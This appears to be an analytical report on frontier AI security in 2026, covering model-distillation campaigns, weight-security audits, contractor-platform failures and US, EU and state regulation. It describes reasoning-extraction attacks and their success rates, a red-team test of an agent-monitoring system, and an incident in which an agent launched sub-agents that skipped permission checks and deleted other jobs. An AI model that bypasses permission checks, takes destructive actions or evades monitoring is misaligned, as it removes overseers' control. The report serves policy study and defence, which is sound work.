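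OpenAI also reported a campaign against its models. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it later linked more than 15,000 users to related activity, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators did not break its encryption or get into a database.

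OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot. It offered no hard evidence for this, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI did not say how many of the requests succeeded, and that Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

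The US government supports the companies' general claim. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 9 September 2026). The agencies recommended that providers improve detection, change a model's responses when they suspect distillation, and share intelligence with each other (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

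The accusers have a commercial interest, and outsiders can't check their logs. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much any student model learned from them. The evidence of large-scale collection is much stronger than the evidence about how far it improved a particular model.

### Limits on accounts, volume and visible reasoning

Since the student's ability depends on the number of answers, an obvious control is a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can make. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. With a limit of 100 a day per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to send as many requests, but the limit would also have hampered programmers who let Claude work on their code all day.

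Other campaigns stayed well below any practical per-account limit. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day per account. In OpenAI's July campaign, the average was about two. A developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as similar prompts or shared payment details, and limit the whole group. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to a particular organisation instead of banning them one by one.

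Rate limits are only useful if accounts are hard to replace. When Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February, other accounts replaced them within hours, and one network of resellers managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Just Security. Anthropic now requires some users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or access from a country it doesn't serve. This makes each new account more expensive, but it doesn't stop someone from using an access key stolen from a legitimate customer. It also can't stop a reseller from saving and selling its customers' conversations, which is how SenseTime obtained some of its training data.

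Developers also hide the model's written reasoning, which can contain useful information that the final answer leaves out. Claude gives users a summary instead, and OpenAI encrypts the full version. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports that automated attackers that adapted to the defences recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. For reasoning about the current request, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

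OpenAI trained the newer model to refuse such requests and added filters to detect them. According to IT之家, the service also discards protected reasoning if someone has changed the earlier messages it was based on, and older models with weaker safeguards can't read that reasoning.

The reported success rate for attempts to recover earlier reasoning was about 54% before the changes and 0.2% after them. This is a large improvement, but a low average can hide a few methods that work reliably. Anthropic describes a company that tried more than 12,000 different requests, most of which failed, and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If 0.2% of 12,000 methods worked every time, the company would have 24 reliable methods.

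Hiding the reasoning may also make less difference than these figures suggest. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. The first copy was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the second only on what customers normally see, including summaries. The first usually did better after initial training. OKDIARIO reports that after further training, the first did better only when the students could use the most computing power tested, and the second did better with less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. That seems fair, but a student can evidently learn a lot from ordinary answers.

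*The Distillation Game* points out that the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate, so no developer can remove everything a student model could learn from. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for customers to see why the model made a mistake.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the data collected by distillers by 90–99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). With that reduction, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still collect between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges. Anthropic's research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so the lower figure might still be useful. The same article cites anonymous sources saying that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to Astra because OpenAI's defences were looser. Nobody has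 published evidence for this, but it would fit what Anthropic says Z.AI did when Fable proved too difficult.

Vetting users before they get any access appears to work better. As of September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. A developer can't vet everyone for a product it wants to sell to millions of people, but it can keep the most dangerous abilities out of the public tier. Safeguards of this kind made Z.AI give up on Fable, although a student model trained on Fable's ordinary coding answers might still pick up some of the same skills.

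## When an audit finds protection too weak

Protection for model weights that was adequate a year ago may be inadequate now, even if nobody has weakened it. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its weights will become harder to protect, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of the document. One reason it gave is that stealing weights becomes more attractive as developers make it harder to copy a model through its outputs. The company also keeps adding computing sites, and the providers that run them don't all have equally mature security.

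The security gap is the difference between the level of protection a model's abilities require and the level an audit finds. If Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, requires SL3 and its developer has only SL2, the gap is one level. The size of the gap matters less than which attackers it lets in. A one-level gap between SL2 and SL3 exposes Heron to criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, while a one-level gap between SL4 and SL5 exposes it only to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

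### Weights that already exist

If a developer discovers before training a model that its security is too weak, it can delay training until the protection is ready. Responding is harder when the weights are already on a server that the auditor has found to be weak.

| Response | Effect on existing weights | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training | Stops the model from becoming more valuable to steal | The latest saved copy |
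| Delay release | Avoids putting copies on the many machines that would serve customers | Copies used for research and testing |
| Remove copies or close sites | Gives attackers fewer places to steal from | The remaining copies |
| Narrow access | Leaves fewer employees to bribe or impersonate | Flaws that let an intruder in without a login |
| Accept and disclose the risk | None | Every copy, though governments and customers can act on the warning |

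An audit can make the third response much more effective by identifying the weakest site. Suppose Heron's weights are stored at four sites. Three have a 2% chance of theft each year and the fourth has a 15% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 20%. Closing the fourth site cuts this to about 6%, while closing one of the others cuts it only to about 18%.

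None of these responses helps if a thief already has a copy. If Heron spent six months on a server with a 10% yearly chance of theft, there is about a 5% chance that it was stolen before the audit. The developer should therefore fix the server and search its old logs for signs of theft. Clean logs are only mildly reassuring, because skilled intruders can go unnoticed for years.

Deleting every copy of a model would prevent future theft but also destroy the model. A less drastic option is to keep only one copy, encrypted and offline, where nobody can use it until the protection improves.

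A developer that accepts the risk and discloses it has judged that the benefits of continuing outweigh the expected harm. Disclosure lets outsiders question that judgement, but a detailed description of the weaknesses would also help attackers. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold the information that outsiders most need to assess the decision.

### What auditors examine

Auditors can start with documents, such as security policies, lists of people with access and records of past incidents. These show what the company intends to do and who is responsible, but they are weak evidence of what actually happens. For example, Heron's developer might have a written rule that two people must approve any access to the weights, but also have an old automated account that nobody put under the rule.

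To check the live configuration, an auditor looks at the settings on the machines, counts the accounts that can read the weights, and searches for stray copies. This shows whether a control was in place on the day of the check, on the systems the auditor knew about. Someone may change a setting the next week, or the company may have forgotten to list a server.

In a staged attack, a hired team tries to reach the weights or a harmless stand-in file. If the team succeeds, the company knows that at least one route exists. If it fails, the company knows only that this team couldn't find a route in the time it had. Ten people working for six weeks put in 60 person-weeks. RAND's strongest class of attacker, with about 1,000 people working for years, would put in more than 800 times as much effort in the first year alone. A failed staged attack can therefore be fairly good evidence that security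 meets SL3, but it is very poor evidence that it meets SL5.

In insider scenarios, the attacking team starts with an employee's access, such as an engineer's laptop and login. These tests show how much damage one employee could do and how soon someone would notice. They can't show how likely an employee is to give in to bribery or blackmail, because auditors can't ethically try either on staff.

Anthropic let a staff member of METR, an outside organization, spend three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat the system that monitors Anthropic's own use of its models. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The exercise tested monitoring of AI agents, not weight security, but it illustrates what a staged attack can add to a document review.

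The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that none of the newly found weaknesses was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This is limited reassurance, because Anthropic concedes that the system has simple ways to switch monitoring off. Anthropic described them only in the unredacted version of its August report.

### Outside reviewers

Companies have a reason to prefer a favourable audit, so the reviewer's independence matters. A reviewer is more independent if someone other than the company chooses and pays them, and if they can publish an unfavourable conclusion without the company's permission. Unless the law requires an audit, the company usually controls at least what the reviewer can access.

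Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed non-public material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

Reviewers need enough access to reach such conclusions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels of access for people who test what models can do:

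- At the first level, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its outputs, with minimal information about how the company built it.
- The second adds a limited view of the model's internals and substantial information about it.
- The third allows full examination and retraining of the model, with comprehensive information.

Time matters too. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

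A security auditor needs different access. To find Heron's bad server, an auditor has to see network diagrams, logs, settings and staff permissions, but rarely has to run Heron and never needs a copy of the weights.

Giving evaluators and auditors this access creates new risks. A capability evaluator who has a model without safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack, or work out details of its architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. A security auditor learns where a company's defences are weakest. An auditor that works for several AI companies might accidentally pass one company's secrets to another. It would also be an attractive target for thieves, because its files could reveal weaknesses at every client.

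Charnock and colleagues think companies can mitigate most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. Reviewers can use accounts that expire automatically and give access only to what their task requires. They can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room at the company, and the company can record what they open. These methods take staff time, which is another reason companies limit access.

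Confidentiality agreements protect the company's secrets but may stop the reviewer from explaining a bad result. One partial solution is to let the reviewer judge the redactions. For an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR the full text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic's August 2026 report had less outside scrutiny. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but hadn't. Anthropic gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal documents and Slack channels and asked it to review a draft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review took 24 minutes. It acknowledged the model's conflict of interest and found the draft largely faithful, but criticised one section as too reassuring and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident.

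Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms. But a model trained by Anthropic, working only from records the company provides, is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer.

### The gap in late 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah reports that Reuters could not independently verify the story and that neither company immediately replied to its request for comment.

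Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what they need to defend against a state like China, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). She thinks they should isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict what employees can see. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies should be required to do much more.

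ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) paraphrases both companies' replies to the report. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, but that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in its reply as reported.

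Anthropic had already conceded much of this in August. In its report, it wrote that its ASL-3 protections were still not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together several previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer had reached that standard. The report listed ten security controls, including limits on outbound data and hourly login checks for powerful cloud accounts. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so readers can't tell which controls to rely on.

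All this is good evidence that neither company has reached SL4. The evidence that they fall short of SL3 is weaker because it comes from two anonymous people and one named expert, and it's unclear from the reports who carried out the assessments or whether they included staged attacks. "At or just below" could also mean that one company has reached SL3 and the other hasn't.

Whether SL3 is too low depends on what the companies' models can do. For models that can help with known biological weapons, Google recommends less than SL3, so by Google's standard there may be no gap. For Astra's hacking ability, nobody can calculate the gap because OpenAI hasn't named the security level that a Critical model needs.

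Whether Anthropic's security is too weak for models that could help create novel biological weapons depends on how the threshold is worded. In February 2026, Anthropic recommended that the industry have security roughly at SL4 for any model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team create such weapons. It has since changed the threshold to models that can functionally substitute for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may significantly help such teams but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic might therefore have been a full level below its February recommendation for the industry, but it has no gap to report under the new threshold.

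The narrower threshold may be the better one. thezvi thinks it is reasonable to focus on whether scarce expertise stops being a barrier, but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. Either way, a company that can redefine a threshold can close a security gap without improving its security.

A new ability may also make the gap more serious than it appears from these thresholds. US officials said in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, though it said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Intelligence agencies may already be storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. If so, they could use a stolen model with this ability immediately. Better encryption can't protect messages they have already copied, even if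 defenders adapt to AI-assisted attacks, as Google expects.

### Two failures on contractors' platforms

Protections other than weight security can be weaker than a company believes. In August, Anthropic also disclosed two failures on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers and generate training data.

The larger problem concerned the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the contractors' platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A software flag intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the log of what the filters would have caught.

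Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the low-resourced attackers the filters are meant to stop. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have been hired by a vendor before April 2026.

The Next Web's account doesn't explain what led Anthropic to discover the problem. The company could have caught it much earlier by comparing the platforms' traffic, about 400,000 exchanges a day, with the filters' logs, which contained none of those exchanges. The same comparison would have shown an auditor that the filters required by the policy weren't running, which reading the policy alone would not have revealed.

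To look for past misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the users had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors ask for dangerous material to test the model. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

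The weakness of this review is that staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, even though a red-teaming job would have been the natural cover for an attacker. If five of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have included at least one of them only about a third of the time. Anthropic still considers it very unlikely that the failure increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That's plausible, since building a weapon would probably require help over many weeks. But the company could have strengthened its conclusion with little extra work by reading the other 348 transcripts.

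The second failure was smaller but involved a stronger model. A few contractors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to the restricted Mythos Preview, which ran there without biological filters.

Anthropic learned of the contractors' misuse from an outside tip in April 2026 rather than detecting it itself. It cut off the access within 90 minutes and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors obtained no model weights or customer data.

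A third incident in the report also came to light by accident. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these agents deleted many other jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring records to confirm this.

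The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", but it did not consider the contractors' platforms. In August, Anthropic corrected that rating to "low" because of the filter failure and said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models do serious harm on their own, from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributes this to recent cybersecurity incidents, so it was a separate change. Both changes are hard to interpret because Anthropic has no strict definition of "low" or "very low". Readers can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk is higher, but not whether it has doubled or grown tenfold.

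### Whether Anthropic met its 2025 standard

While Anthropic's 2025 policy was in force, critics argued online that the company probably wasn't meeting its own ASL-3 security standard. They were concerned that executives and data-centre managers at the partner companies that run Claude may control the machines that process its weights, even if they have no permission to access the weights. One critic estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to steal the weights.

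The dispute partly depends on whether another company's executives count as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard didn't cover. If they do, Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop them, though few readers of the policy would have guessed that the exception for insiders included them. If they don't, Anthropic had to be well protected against them, and the critics doubted that it was.

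An Anthropic employee replied that the standard did cover partner staff who could physically reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. The employee thought Anthropic was highly protected against these staff and broadly met both the letter and the spirit of the standard. The employee also denied that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access, and said Anthropic would treat a theft as a security incident even if the standard didn't cover the thief. The employee was giving a personal impression and did not know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

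The reply settles the question of scope in the critics' favour, because it includes these people among those Anthropic had to protect against. But it doesn't show that the protection worked. Testing an insider scenario could provide much better evidence. Auditors would start with the access of a senior data-centre manager at each partner and try to reach the weights. Anthropic could publish whether they succeeded without revealing how.

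The December reports don't settle the dispute either. Unlike ASL-3, SL3 makes no exception for sophisticated insiders, so a company could fall short of SL3 and still meet ASL-3.

### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's earlier policies required an automatic pause in training or lockdown of the weights if there was a security gap, whatever competitors were doing. The company dropped this unconditional pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

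Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while others continued, less careful competitors could set the pace and it could lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said it could no longer specify far in advance which tests would show that a model had reached a threshold or what protections would then be adequate.

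The new policy relies more on public disclosure, through the safety roadmap and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a roadmap goal just because the company has failed to reach it.

thezvi objects to this kind of flexibility. Companies should keep commitments they made in advance even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model can easily find reasons for an exception. thezvi accepts that companies sometimes need to relax their rules, but thinks they now do it far too easily, especially when a decision is pending.

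The August report is some evidence for Anthropic's side. The company disclosed embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet, and thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, came to welcome them. Under the old pledge, admitting weak protection could have stopped the company's training, which would have given it a reason to hire a lenient auditor. But honest reporting helps only if somebody acts on it, because disclosing a weakness doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model.

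Anthropic's argument about competitors is also least convincing when one company is clearly ahead, because a thief can't steal an equally good model from a careless rival. In August, Anthropic was using an unreleased model, Model 2, internally, and thezvi thought it was probably the best in the world. If so, the case for an unconditional pledge was strongest then.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises a delay if it is clearly in the lead with a model that can automate AI research, but it says none of its models has reached that threshold. On a test of diagnosing past problems in Anthropic's own research, Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. At that point, it would recommend roughly SL4 security for the industry. Since even SL3 takes six to twelve months to introduce, work on SL4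 should start well before a model scores 85%.

Companies can still stop work without a binding pledge, as OpenAI did with some of its work on Astra in August, but this depends on management agreeing that the gap is serious. Anthropic still plans to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so an audit that found them weaker would show that the company had not followed its plan. But if an audit found that a state could steal Model 2, Anthropic's policy would not require a pause, because the company did not design ASL-3 to stop such an attack.

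## Laws and government orders that tie controls to capability

Anthropic was free to drop its pause pledge because it had written the pledge itself. A law can remove that freedom, but most current laws on frontier AI let developers choose their own protections.

| Legal design | Who tests | Who sets the control | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a framework and follow it | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators or auditors | The developer | A fine for breaking its own rules |
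| Security standard set by the state | Licensed or government examiners | A public agency | Fines, liability or an order to fix the problem |
| Government decision on a particular model | A government agency | Officials or a judge | Penalties for releasing or exporting the model anyway |

Legislators have mostly required developers to publish information. The US government has also intervened against particular models. Detailed government security standards are still only proposals.

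### Publishing a framework and following it

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Regulators use training computation as a proxy for ability because they can measure it before anyone tests the model. The proxy is rough because a model can learn skills from a stronger model's answers with far less computation.

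The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code asks each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. It must cover states and other attackers only if the developer expects them to attack, given what its models can do. This goal is close to RAND's SL3.

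The code doesn't specify which security level each capability requires. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could set these levels itself. In one example, the developer must reach SL3 before it develops a model with a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. It must also verify customers' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR notes that the code doesn't prescribe SL3 for this capability, so another signatory could choose a different level.

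A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. But it covers more models as open-weight models improve. If open-weight models trail the frontier in other abilities by the four to seven months estimated for hacking, a frontier model could become exempt within a year, even if nobody has decided that its abilities are safe to spread.

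California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Tam in *United States*. The law requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, but the law doesn't specify how skilled an attacker the protection must stop. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In an earlier example, moving from SL3 to SL4 cost $60 million a year, so fines alone would justify the move only if a company expected at least sixty maximum fines a year.

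SB 53 also makes an ambitious framework riskier to publish than a modest one, because each additional promise is one the company could break. The law does not forbid a developer from weakening its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois' SB 315 requires developers to protect model weights, and Tam reports that it will also require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the three state laws share the same core requirements.

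The Illinois audits could be an improvement, since a compliance auditor might have caught the missing biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. But checking compliance doesn't establish whether the policy itself is adequate. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes all three states' laws for not requiring a developer's practices to deal adequately with the risk.

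### A voluntary review with a secret benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. R&D World (2026) reports that the request is triggered by a model's cyber capability, measured by a classified benchmark, and that the administration decides what counts as a "covered frontier model". The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

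The administration finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part. Altman, however, said that OpenAI had submitted Astra.

A benchmark of hacking skill should be a better guide to danger than the amount of computing used in training. But developers can't set an alert threshold below the benchmark's threshold if they don't know what it is. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a compromise based on export controls, for which the government spent decades publishing unclassified limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could publish the abilities that trigger a review without publishing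 the test.

Semafor's *View* is less concerned about the secrecy. It argues that the government has little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the review's real use is to give officials a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities. That is a reasonable purpose, but it makes the review more a source of intelligence than a control on the model.

A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not set off the cyber trigger. The 30-day period also does not help with a model that its developer never plans to release, such as the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Semafor cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top models from US developers and exempt cheaper ones.

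The government's limited capacity to test is another weakness. A group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) was responsible for developing the framework, but the civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department has an annual budget of only $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that in November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. OpenAI's search for Linux flaws cost $1.2 million, so the centre's annual budget would pay for about eight such searches.

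### The bar on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department imposed a much stricter control by telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

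The administration cited national security. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, which dates the bar to 13 June, says the reported reasons were that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models and that users could, in limited cases, get past the safeguards on public ones. The first reason may refer partly to the contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission that spring.

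The shutdown lasted nineteen days, so access returned around 1 July. De Mooy writes that the government's dealings with developers that summer had no published criteria or defined timelines. Outsiders therefore had no official standard for judging whether Anthropic had fixed the problem or the government had changed its mind.

Restricting access by nationality did not address either of the reported findings well. If unauthorised people had reached a restricted model, the developer needed to revoke their access, close the route they had used and check its other accounts. A nationality check would not have stopped an American contractor with a stolen key. If users could get past the public model's safeguards, the developer needed better filters or a temporary block on the abilities those filters had failed to protect, because a jailbreak works the same way for users of any nationality.

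A nationality rule fits better if the main fear is a foreign intelligence service, but it still blocks far too many people. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, has a million users, 600,000 of them foreign, and that 100 users are attackers, 80 of them foreign. A perfect nationality check would cut off 7,499 honest users for every attacker it stopped, and 20 attackers would still have access. A real check would stop fewer attackers, because a spy agency can use a false identity or an American's account.

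The order also covered every use of the models, so customers could not use Fable 5 even to summarise a contract. The model was already refusing cyber questions so broadly that users had complained, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Mythos 5 was restricted to approved users, so reviewing those users might have been enough.

Imposing a broad restriction quickly may be justified while officials find out how serious a problem is, because they can lift an order in weeks but nobody can undo an attack on a power grid. The Commerce Department probably also used export law because it already had that power, and export law focuses on foreign persons. But Homeland Security News Wire argues that the bar also hurt security by creating uncertainty among defenders and wasting part of the time they had to fix flaws before attackers got similar tools.

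This informal process affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. De Mooy includes the two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6 in it, and ARI describes the June restrictions as licensing in all but name. That description fits their effect, although the June order had ruled out a formal licence.

### Hazard levels set by the government

Other proposals would replace case-by-case pressure with a common standard. The news outlet NOTUS sent out one such proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, with a newsletter on 17 November 2026. The proposal is unsigned, so it is hard to judge how much political support it has.

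*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI models, each with required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

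The proposal is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. These comparisons are useful because they tie a hazard to specific precautions, but they help less with classifying a model. A laboratory usually knows which virus it is storing and how dangerous it is, while a model can gain abilities from new tools or another month of training, so examiners would have to reassess it repeatedly.

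Six months also looks optimistic, since RAND took about two years to get from its first benchmarks to detailed controls for SL3 alone. The agencies could adopt RAND's work for part of the scale, but they would still have to decide which abilities call for SL3 and which for SL4, and the companies disagree about that. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected more broadly that the most important requirements in proposed federal rules rely on evaluation methods, metrics and certified assessors that don't yet exist.

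A government scale would still improve on the current system by preventing companies from rewriting their own thresholds and by reducing the competitive disadvantage that careful developers face against careless ones.

The proposal would place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. The examiners would check whether each model's safeguards match its hazard and protect it from theft and misuse. They could also run insider-threat scenarios, including at a developer's data-centre partners.

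The document is much less clear about what happens after a bad inspection. It doesn't specify whether examiners could stop the training or release of a commercial model that failed. It describes civil liability and penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly disregard warnings, but in its section on military and intelligence AI.

RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce common security standards. The authorities behind those regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards, so they combined incentives with penalties to change what was in a company's interest. By that measure, a hazard scale is incomplete if it has no stated consequence for most models.

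In November, California's government recommended that the state set baseline standards for safety and security, and that licensed independent organisations turn them into tests. These organisations would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). Regulators could learn about weaknesses that companies redact from their public reports. The recommendations aren't binding and need approval from the legislature. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state has already passed laws on independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors.

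In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. ARI's blueprint would keep the companies' frameworks but require them to meet federal minimums, which may be easier to introduce than a new scale. Six technology chiefs signed a White House accord that month, which relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will have a new chance to legislate when they take control of Congress in 2027, but Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry.

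### Powers to stop a model

Several proposals would give officials clearer powers over individual models than they had in June.

| Proposal | What justifies stopping the model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act, a House bill | The developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations after a review | Federal officials |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
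| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control | State officials at once, with court review afterwards |

The House bill would require reviews before release, covering chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and that a developer could go ahead with the release if the government missed its deadline. R&D World cites an estimate that leading developers released a new frontier model every 49 days, at the median, in the first part of 2026, so a full 60-day review would last longer than the median gap between models.

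Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators could take payment from the company they evaluate, as long as the payment didn't depend on their findings. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. OpenAI's finding in August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra probably wouldn't have counted as an imminent risk, so under this bill the government could act only well after a company following its own framework should have acted.

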